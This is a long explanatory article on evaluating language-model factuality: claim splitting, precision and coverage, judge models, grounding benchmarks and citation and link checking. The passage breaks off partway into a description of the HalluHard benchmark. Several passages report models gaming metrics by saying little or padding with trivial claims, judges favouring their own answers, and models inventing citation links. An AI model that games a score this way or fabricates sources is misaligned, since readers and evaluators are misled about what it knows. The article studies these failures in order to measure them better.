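Take an invented sentence: "Ana Ruiz, a Spanish marine biologist, won the Lindqvist Medal in 2014 for her study of kelp forests off Norway." A splitter that keeps identifying details together, as VeriScore's definition suggests, might produce two claims:

1. Ana Ruiz is a Spanish marine biologist.
2. Ana Ruiz won the Lindqvist Medal in 2014 for her study of kelp forests off Norway.

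A splitter that wants one piece of information per claim, as FActScore does, might produce six:

1. Ana Ruiz is Spanish.
2. Ana Ruiz is a marine biologist.
3. Ana Ruiz won the Lindqvist Medal.
4. Ana Ruiz won the Lindqvist Medal in 2014.
5. Ana Ruiz won the Lindqvist Medal for a study of kelp forests.
6. Ana Ruiz studied kelp forests off Norway.

Both lists are faithful to the sentence. The score depends on which list the grader uses and on what kind of mistake the sentence contains.

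| Mistake | Two claims | Six claims |
|---|---|---|
| She won the medal in 2015 | 1/2 = 50% | 5/6 = 83% |
| She never won the medal | 1/2 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |

Finer splitting reduces the penalty for a single wrong detail because the correct details around it still earn credit, but this doesn't help when several claims share the error. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags could eventually yield "California exists", which would count as another supported claim.

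The differences between splitting methods partly cancel out over many sentences. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied seven methods to the same 6,000 biographies from 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a splitter based on grammatical parsing, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The other six methods all prompted a language model to split the text, and their average scores were between 33.0% and 35.3%.

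Individual models' scores varied more across splitters than the average score did. GPT-4 ranked first with all six prompted splitters, but its score ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%. With the parser, it ranked third, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

Mistakes in splitting an answer may matter less than how finely it is split. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 passages that found problems in 11 of the splits. Correcting them changed those passages' scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120.

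Splitting also doesn't reliably help the checker. In *MiniCheck* (2024), breaking claims into smaller ones barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a gain of about 0.06 in F1 when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. On another dataset, where the smaller claims had no evidence of their own, F1 fell by about 0.07.

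*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that splitting is only one of several weak points. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Changing the group of models that sets *K* moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and it changed the ranking.

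Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods meant to make models more factual. On a common benchmark, these grading choices changed the scores more than any of the methods did. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

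### High precision from saying little

Precision measures only the claims an answer contains, so it doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledged this when they introduced FActScore. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that says she was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she became queen. Every statement could be true, and the reader would still miss the turning point of the story. Min and colleagues recommended reporting a model's refusal rate and average number of claims alongside its score.

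A model can score highest on precision while writing very little. Amatya and colleagues trained one model on short questions, and when they asked it for biographies, each biography was about one sentence long. It made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, of which 0.4 were supported. Its precision of 0.374 was the highest of the six models tested, but its recall was only 0.019.

Less extreme differences in length also affect precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early errors caused later ones, they planted a false statement in the first sentence, but the sentences after it were about as accurate as before. The better explanation was that the model gave its most reliable facts first and then ran out of them. Comparing models by precision alone therefore favours one that stops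 early over one that gives the same reliable facts and then adds some less reliable ones.

A model can also say a lot without saying much. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained models to write obvious or repetitive statements, such as that a footballer is a professional player and is part of a squad, and these models easily reached a precision above 80%. The remedy they propose keeps only claims that don't imply one another, and weights each by how informative it is:

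weight = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are those true of anyone with a biography, such as being a person. A claim that is nearly certain given those facts gets a weight close to zero. This discourages padding but doesn't penalize omission, because an answer with only three claims, all surprising and true, would still have perfect precision.

### When the full list of facts is known

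To measure omission exactly, a tester needs a complete list of what an answer should include. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1, where a program can derive such a list from detailed published timing data. The data shows when each driver stopped for tyres, which tyres they changed to, whether a manoeuvre worked and how much time it gained. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 7,253 decisions from 157 races, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. A model has to explain a decision using the data it is given, and the grader measures the share of its claims that the data supports and the share of the listed facts that it states correctly.

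In the abstract, Santillana reports that the most precise frontier model, Grok 4.3, had a precision of 0.89 but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts, and came last by F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.89 × 0.46 / (0.89 + 0.46) = 0.61

These figures come from the Portuguese part of a test sample of 207 decisions, and the other languages tell a different story.

| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Rank by F1 among six frontier models |
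|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 6th |
| Grok 4.3, Spanish | 0.901 | 0.710 | 0.794 | 2nd |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 1st |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 1st |

Even in Portuguese, Grok came last only narrowly, with four other models scoring between 0.617 and 0.648. The result at the top of the ranking is more robust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision of the six models in Portuguese but by far the highest F1, because it covered 84% of the facts while no other model covered more than about half. A second test, on weather forecasts, showed a similar but milder effect because a forecast has fewer facts to leave out.

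Santillana tested whether asking for every fact would raise coverage, using English prompts and five of the models. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. This is an odd result, and the paper's low coverage figures need careful reading. In some runs, limits on how fast the grader could call the model kept it from extracting claims, and it silently recorded zeros. This reversed a ranking until Santillana scored the answers again. The paper doesn't link that fault to this experiment, but the result needs replication before anyone concludes that prompting can't help.

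The list is complete only for the kinds of fact the program is written to detect. One model, explaining how a driver had held off a rival, named Verstappen as the teammate he was protecting and linked the episode to a title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the grader had no category for them, so it left them out of the score and gave the answer perfect precision.

### Coverage without a complete list

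Few questions have a list like this. Nobody can list everything relevant to a question about the causes of a war, and how much belongs in the answer depends on who is asking. F1@K avoids the problem by counting supported claims, regardless of which facts they state. A biography of Mary I could reach *K* with details of her childhood and never mention that she became queen. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) add in *Beyond Precision* that a target based on what other models write can't establish what a good answer needs. If every model tends to omit the same thing, the target can't be used to detect the omission.

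They build a list from documents instead. Their system retrieves pages relevant to the question, extracts the facts and merges duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The highest-rated facts form the list of what an answer should include, and an answer gets more credit for covering the important ones:

weighted coverage = total importance of covered facts / total importance of listed facts

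On biographies, the six models Jafari and colleagues tested covered 3.0% to 10.9% of the facts when all counted equally, compared with 30.3% to 44.4% on LongFact. But precision on the biographies was also strangely low. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3%, while Zhao and colleagues had measured more than 90% for GPT-4o with the same 183 names. The difference between the two models is far too small to explain that gap. Most of the claims that failed in Jafari and colleagues' test were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the retrieved passages probably lacked much of what the models wrote. If so, a list of essential facts drawn from those passages will have gaps too.

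To make a rubric, an expert writes down before the test the facts that any acceptable answer must contain, and the grader then checks for each one. For the tenant asking about a deposit, the rubric would include the current deadline, so an answer that left it out would lose marks even if everything else in it was true. The grader uses the same list for every model, including models added to the comparison later. Rubrics take expert time to write, and an answer gets no credit for a useful fact that the expert overlooked.

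Some tests check a fixed number of claims from each answer. This keeps costs down and stops long answers from dominating the total, but it doesn't detect omission unless the benchmark also penalizes answers with too few claims. Suppose the grader checks ten claims per answer and an evasive answer contains only four, all true. Its score is 100% if the grader divides by four and 40% if it divides by ten. The second rule is the recall part of F1@K with *K* set to 10, so it doesn't measure whether the four claims were the ones that mattered. FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, disqualifies responses that evade the request but doesn't measure how much the others leave out.

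## Judging whether a document supports an answer

Scores from SAFE and VeriScore depend on what their searches find. Many other tests avoid this by fixing the evidence in advance. The tester gives the model a document, asks it to summarise it or answer a question from it, and checks the response only against that document. A person, a small specialised model or a judge model can do the checking, and all of them make enough mistakes to affect the results.

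### Human graders

Rashkin and colleagues turned their "According to *P*, *s*" test into a two-step procedure. The grader first reads the answer and decides whether its meaning is clear. The researchers hid the source during this step because people who can see it tend to fill in what a vague answer must have meant. The grader then reads the source and decides whether it supports all the information in the answer. An answer fails if any detail is unsupported, if its wording is misleading, or if it omits important context.

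Five of the study's nine trained graders judged each answer. Pairs of graders agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset, about whether the source supported the answer. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders agreed less well with two of the researchers, who tended to be stricter. On 50 examples from each of two datasets, alpha between the graders and the researchers was 0.61 and 0.54. In one disputed case, the answer was about John Adams, but the relevant sentence in the source said only "adams".

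Summaries that stay close to the source score higher under this standard. Among news summaries whose meaning was clear, graders judged that the article fully supported 99.4% of those from a system that only copied sentences, 87.2% of those from a system that wrote its own, and only 54.1% of the highlights that journalists had published with the articles. The other highlights weren't necessarily wrong, but the text of the article didn't support everything in them.

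Human grading is also slow. Even with practice, graders spent more than four minutes on each summary. At that rate, collecting five judgements per answer for a test the size of Google's FACTS Grounding (1,719 answers from each of 15 models) would take more than 9,000 hours.

### Entailment models and judge models

The older way to automate the judgement uses a model trained for natural language inference. The model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second (anyone who accepted the first would normally accept the second), contradicts it, or does neither. "Tenants have 60 days to claim a deposit" entails "A tenant can still claim on day 40" and contradicts "Tenants must claim within 30 days". It neither entails nor contradicts "Tenants need not send a written demand". To measure grounding, a tester enters the document as the first text and a claim as the second, and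 counts the claim as supported if the entailment score is above some threshold.

These models learned mainly from pairs of short texts, so they struggle with long documents. SummaC, an early method, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the document and combines the scores. This can fail when a claim depends on two sentences of the document together. Later detectors compare larger chunks of text or, like MiniCheck, learn from unsupported examples that GPT-4 wrote.

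A judge model needs only a prompt, not special training, but the wording matters a great deal. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompts on 402 answers that people had labelled. With one prompt, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded answers. With another, which included a double-check, it passed only 18% of them but also failed 39% of the grounded ones.

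Under the prompt chosen for GPT-4o, the judge must label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support, and quote the passage behind any "supported" label. In the prompt's example, the document describes apples as red fruits and bananas as yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is labeled contradictory, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled unsupported because the document doesn't mention prices.

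*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on four sets of human-labeled summaries using balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of supported summaries a detector accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
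| HHEM-2.1-Open (small detector) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (mid-sized detector) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (judge model) | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini (judge model) | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

GPT-4o has the best average, 77.4%, but a detector trained for this task can come close to a much larger general model and sometimes beat it. The FaithBench scores are low partly because the benchmark uses articles on which detectors disagreed, and the detectors used to select them included HHEM and GPT-4o. The scores are therefore a better guide to how detectors perform on contested cases than on ordinary ones.

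### FACTS Grounding

The grounding test in the FACTS suite has 1,719 examples written by people. Each consists of a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The longest documents have 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 20,000 words according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The average is about 2,500 tokens. Just over half the documents are medical or legal.

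In one example, the document describes robots that clean skyscraper windows, and the user asks how the robots work and how they could affect people who do that job now. The builders excluded requests that needed mathematics, creativity or expert knowledge, since these could lead a model to go beyond the document. They keep half the examples private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

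Version 2 of the test, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses the same examples with new judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An answer passes only if the judge finds that the document supports every claim in it that needs support. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

This rule penalizes long answers. If every claim had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims would pass 82% of the time and an answer with 30 claims only 55% of the time. A model could therefore raise its score by saying very little. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports that reply, but the reply is useless to the user because it doesn't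 identify any of the challenges.

To prevent this, the judges also decide whether each answer properly addresses the request, and answers that don't are counted as failures. In the first version of the test, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The filter removed only the worst cases, because all three judges then in use had to agree to disqualify an answer. On a labelled test set, each judge seems to have missed 63% to 81% of the evasive answers.

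These are some of the results from December 2025, with a margin of error of about two to three points:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in the suite's recall and search tests but came fourth in the grounding test, behind an older and smaller Gemini model. The model o3 beat GPT-5 on recall but got about half of GPT-5's score on grounding. Knowing a lot and keeping to a document are evidently different abilities. Knowing more about a subject may even make it harder for a model to keep to the document, since it has more to add.

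### How judge errors shrink the gaps between models

Cheng and colleagues checked their judges against human labels on 320 answers, about 79% of them grounded. The published rates fit a split of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers. GPT-5 passed 72.6% of the grounded answers (its recall), and people had labelled 89.3% of the answers it passed as grounded (its precision). These figures are enough to work out how many ungrounded answers it let through:

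1. Grounded answers passed: 0.726 × 252 = 183.
2. All answers passed: 183 / 0.893 = 205.
3. Ungrounded answers passed: 205 − 183 = 22.
4. Share of ungrounded answers passed: 22 / 68 = 32%.

The same steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash give 35 of 68, or 51%. Of the 115 answers in this set that GPT-5 failed, humans had labeled 69 (60%) as grounded.

A judge that passed every answer would have matched the human labels 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (76%). Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a judge when most answers are grounded. The most accurate judge in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 81%, passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. The researchers instead chose by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying grounded and ungrounded answers.

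Now suppose that GPT-5 makes mistakes at these rates whichever model it is grading. If *g* is the share of a model's answers that are really grounded, the share that GPT-5 passes is:

pass rate = 0.726 × g + 0.324 × (1 − g) = 0.324 + 0.403 × g

A model with 80% of its answers grounded would score 64.6%, and a model with 70% would score 60.5%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 4. Averaging in Gemini 2.5 Flash would shrink the gap slightly, to about 3.6 points. The averaged scores would range from 42% for a model that was never grounded to 78% for one that always was.

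Both o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%) scored below the supposed minimum of 42%, which contradicts the assumption. Disqualified answers might explain o3's shortfall, but probably not o4-mini's unless the new judges disqualify far more answers than the old ones did. More likely, the judges pass fewer of o4-mini's ungrounded answers than the validation set would suggest, perhaps because its unsupported claims are easier to spot. The 32% figure is also imprecise. It is based on only 68 ungrounded answers, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

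If the rates vary between models, the scores can be biased toward some of them, which is a worse problem than compression. Suppose two models both have 80% of their answers grounded, but GPT-5 passes 32% of the first model's ungrounded answers and 50% of the second's, because the second model's additions are harder to spot. The second model would score 3.6 points higher just for writing more plausibly, almost as much as it would gain from a real 10-point advantage in grounding. The margins of error in the published table don't account for mistakes by the judges. A difference of 38 points, like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, is hard to attribute to those mistakes alone, but the ranking from second to fourth place means very little.

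### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, runs a simpler test. Each model summarises a set of articles, and the company's detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries below that threshold.

Vectara's original hallucination leaderboard, launched in 2023, used short articles, with a median length of about 217 words. By 2025 the best models had similar scores. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, a summary of Vectara's announcement, the new version has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, including longer and more complex texts from fields such as law, medicine and finance. AI CERTs, a trade site, reports that the lowest hallucination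 rate was 3.3% on the day the new version was released in November 2025.

CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces a May 2026 snapshot in which several well-known models had much higher rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the two larger Claude models, at 9.8%. These rates can't be compared with the much higher failure rates in FACTS Grounding, because the tasks and the detectors differ too much.

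The leaderboard has no equivalent of the FACTS rule against evasive answers. It does count responses of five words or fewer as refusals. But Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at the company, acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article.

Their paper also tests how far the detector can be trusted. FaithBench consists of 75 articles from the original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, and human annotators marked the hallucinations. They called an addition "unwanted" if it was contradicted or unsupported, "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" if they couldn't decide. The HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of articles, because the leaderboard covered all of its articles and the human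 labels covered only the contested ones.

The proposed method, FaithJudge, shows the judge model examples before it grades a summary. The examples are other models' summaries of the same article, with the human annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without examples, and 6 of the 45 pairs were out of order. The judge passed 87% of the consistent summaries and 19% of the unwanted ones, so by the arithmetic used for GPT-5, a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7. But people have to annotate summaries of every article first, so the method can't be used on new documents.

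FaithJudge's own leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of businesses written from structured data, as well as summarization. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists average hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.9% for GPT-4o. Rates can differ greatly between tasks. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 18 of 72 summaries of FaithBench articles but in 1 of 139 answers to questions.

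The 84.0% figure leaves out summaries with benign or questionable additions. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 benign ones, although the article didn't support everything in them. A judge model's knowledge of the world can also affect its verdict, and this can be hard to prevent. In *InteGround*, Jiayang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that models given incomplete evidence for a claim tended to fill the gap from their own knowledge and accept the claim. With errors of this kind, a grounding test measures whether an answer sounds right to another language model instead of whether the document supports it.

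### Judges that grade their own answers

Language models may also favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that the three judges in the first version of FACTS Grounding rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average. On the public half of the examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own answers first among nine models, while the other two judges ranked them fourth. On the private half, all three judges ranked Claude's answers fourth, so a single such comparison can be misleading.

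Tamber and colleagues had three models judge their own and one another's answers, and found little sign that the models favoured their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more hallucinations in its own answers than in o3-mini's (31 against 29), and Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself last. The judges differed much more in strictness, finding hallucinations in 31, 52 and 71 of the same 511 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

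A judge that favours one competitor distorts a ranking more than a strict judge, which lowers every model's score. Using several judges from different companies reduces this favouritism but doesn't remove it. The second version of FACTS Grounding dropped its Claude judge, so any remaining advantage goes to models from Google and OpenAI. The two models that serve as judges also ranked second and third on the benchmark. The results table gives only the average of their verdicts, so readers can't tell whether either one favoured itself.

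### Whether a good detector stays good on other data

Developers often choose an automatic scorer because it did well on a published dataset. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether this is reliable in their June 2026 audit, *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* They ran eight scorers on 1,610 examples from four datasets, in which people had labelled whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in a generated answer. They measured the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

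| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Of the eight scorers, the entailment model was the best on AttributedQA, which has short claims. It was close to useless on LFQA, which has long answers, and counting shared words worked far better there. But it was also the best scorer on HAGRID, which also has long answers but much shorter cited evidence, so answer length alone doesn't explain its failure on LFQA. No scorer did well on ExpertQA.

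Ding and colleagues also tried an obvious rule for choosing a scorer, taking the one with the best average on three of the datasets and using it on the fourth. The chosen scorer fell short of the best available one by 0.17 on average. For AttributedQA, for example, the rule picked BERTScore (0.69) over the entailment model (0.90). MiniCheck was the safest single choice of the eight, but they recommend testing any scorer on human-labelled examples from the data where it will be used. They did not test whether a bad choice of scorer would change the ranking of complete systems. That would depend on how the scorer's errors are distributed across the systems.

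The scores of a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, varied less across the four datasets, from 0.73 to 0.92. But the model cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers and gave no usable score for 15% of the examples.

In the audit, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also independently labeled 160 examples. The two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47). Agreement between judges from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. They may make the same errors because they were trained on similar text, in which case adding more judges to a panel would not remove those errors. Some of the human labels may also be wrong, especially on ExpertQA, where the models matched only about 60% of them, but the audit doesn't show how many.

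### Kinds of support

Even a perfect yes-or-no verdict would leave out how the document supports the claim. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, give the example of a fictional company report containing the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked four commercial systems for the company's revenue for the quarter. One repeated the figure, one quoted more of the sentence, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million. The last answer assumes that the user meant total revenue, but a grader would probably pass all four.

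The differences matter more when the question calls for judgement. If a user asks whether the company is doing well, no sentence in the report settles it. The model has to choose which figures count as evidence and what "well" means, and the user may disagree with either choice. Sarkar and colleagues want evaluations to label the relation between claim and source, with categories such as these:

| Relation | If the source says "The cat sat on the mat" |
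|---|---|
| Direct quotation | "The cat sat on the mat" |
| Paraphrase | "It sat on the mat" |
| Deduction | The cat is able to sit |
| Deduction that needs an assumption | An animal sat on the mat, given that a cat is an animal |

Readers rarely have time to check everything, and these labels would show them where to look. Someone who trusts the source can accept a quotation almost at once, but a conclusion that depends on an unstated assumption deserves more thought. Sarkar and colleagues also worry that a plain "supported" label discourages readers from asking how a claim is supported.

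They have not yet built or tested the scheme, and they raise the main practical objection themselves. Almost any inference arguably needs some unstated assumption, so the categories may multiply until annotators can't apply them consistently. Evidence suggests this risk is serious. Trained graders using Rashkin and colleagues' yes-or-no question reached an alpha of only 0.69 to 0.79. FaithBench's annotators agreed less about benign and questionable additions than about clear errors. When Tamber and colleagues had FaithJudge sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign ones correctly.

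Those finer labels distinguish kinds of error, while Sarkar and colleagues mostly want to distinguish kinds of support. Some of their categories should be easier to apply. For example, a computer can check for a direct quotation by matching the text. Separating quotations from everything else would tell a reader something useful and avoid the harder question of where paraphrase ends and inference begins.

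### When the document is wrong

All of these methods assume the document is correct, so a judge should pass the tenancy chatbot's outdated 60-day deadline. Suppose the model had also learned about the new law in training and added that the deadline is now 30 days. The answer should then fail, because the leaflet doesn't support that sentence. Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not use outside knowledge in their test, even where it conflicts with the document. This is a reasonable way to isolate one ability, but it means a model would be penalised for adding the correct deadline, which could save the tenant's deposit.

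Some newer benchmarks record more than whether a document supports a claim. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gives models a short data summary about a neighbourhood and labels both the source of every claim in their answers (the summary or training) and whether the claim is correct. A claim can therefore count as correct but ungrounded, or grounded but incorrect.

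*GaRAGe*, by Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), examines the quality of the evidence. Human annotators labelled more than 35,000 retrieved passages for 2,366 questions and marked about 8% of the passages as outdated. When the benchmark counted support only from passages labelled as relevant, Gemini 1.5's score fell from 70.5% to 59.4%, and it lost first place to Amazon's Nova Pro. More than a tenth of Gemini's answers had passed only because they relied on passages that didn't properly address the question. The labels cover relevance and age but not accuracy, so a recent, relevant passage with factual errors would still count as good evidence.

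## Checking citations against their sources

In a grounding test the tester picks the document, but in everyday use a chatbot with web search picks its own sources and links its sentences to them. A reader who wants to check a sentence therefore has to start from the link. The link gives the reader a reason to believe the sentence only if it opens a page and the source exists with the title and author the answer gives. The source must also be about the same subject, support the particular claim, and come from someone credible.

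Recent systems do much better on the early conditions than on the later ones, so they look better grounded when the tester stops checking early in this chain.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Here is an invented answer with four citations:

> The Orrin Bridge has a troubled history. It opened in 1931 (source A). It cost £2 million, twice the original estimate (source B). Engineers closed it in 1987 after finding cracks in the deck (sources C and D). It reopened two years later.

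Source A gives the opening date. Source B gives the cost but mentions no estimate. Source C reports that the bridge closed in 1987, and source D reports that engineers had found cracks in the deck just before.

Among sentences that need a citation, citation recall is the share whose cited sources together fully support them. The introductory remark needs no citation. Of the other four sentences, only those about the opening and the closure are fully supported, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Citation precision is the share of citations that help fully support their sentence. Sources A, C and D do, but source B does not because half of its sentence has no support, so citation precision is 3/4, or 75%.

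Benchmarks apply these definitions differently. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research systems, a sentence that states a concrete fact without citing anything gets a recall score of zero. For precision, the judge model only checks whether the source supports some key points of the sentence. Source B would pass that test, which would raise the answer's citation precision to 100%. Like FActScore, neither recall nor precision penalises omission. If the answer left out the sentences about the cost and the reopening, both scores would be perfect.

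Liu, Zhang and Liang used this pair of measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Human raters checked answers from four search chatbots. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Chatbots whose answers raters found more fluent and useful tended to have less accurate citations, though with only four systems this could be chance.

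*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits the claim-level versions of the measures to ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. ALCE replaced the human raters with an entailment model, which checks whether all the passages cited for a sentence, taken together, entail it. A citation counts against precision if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that one. On questions that call for long explanations, even the best systems of 2023 lacked full citation support about half the time.

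### Links that lead nowhere

The easiest fault to detect is a link that doesn't open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish pages that once existed from addresses that a model had made up. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

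They tested ten systems on the same set of research questions. Two were deep research agents, which run a long series of searches and write a cited report from what they find. The other eight were chatbots with ordinary web search. These are six of the results:

| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
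| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues count a genuine page as hallucinated if the archive never copied it. This raises their hallucination rates, so it is doubtful that the rates are conservative lower bounds, as they describe them.

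The mix of stale and hallucinated links is still evidence of where a model got its addresses. Going by the published rates, four OpenAI models with search produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any. Ordinary decay would have left some archived pages, so these models probably made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that it had retrieved those pages or found them in an out-of-date index.

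The two deep research agents had a pooled hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search chatbots. This difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general, because Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the pooled links and OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than the chatbots' average.

A larger test checked 168,021 links that three newer models gave in answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. Gemini also cited the fewest pages, about 11 per question compared with 46 for GPT-5.1, so a longer list of links doesn't mean the links are more reliable.

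Dead links are also the easiest fault to repair. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. For the three larger models, the program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors.

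The experiment measured only whether the links worked. A model can replace a dead link with any live page, including one unrelated to the claim.

### HalluHard and the contents of real sources

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) automated this on a large scale in *HALLUHARD*. Their benchmark, released that February, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. The medical questions come from published guidelines.

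Each conversation has three turns. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question, including the follow-ups, carries an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text. For the three fields other than programming, the grading works as follows:

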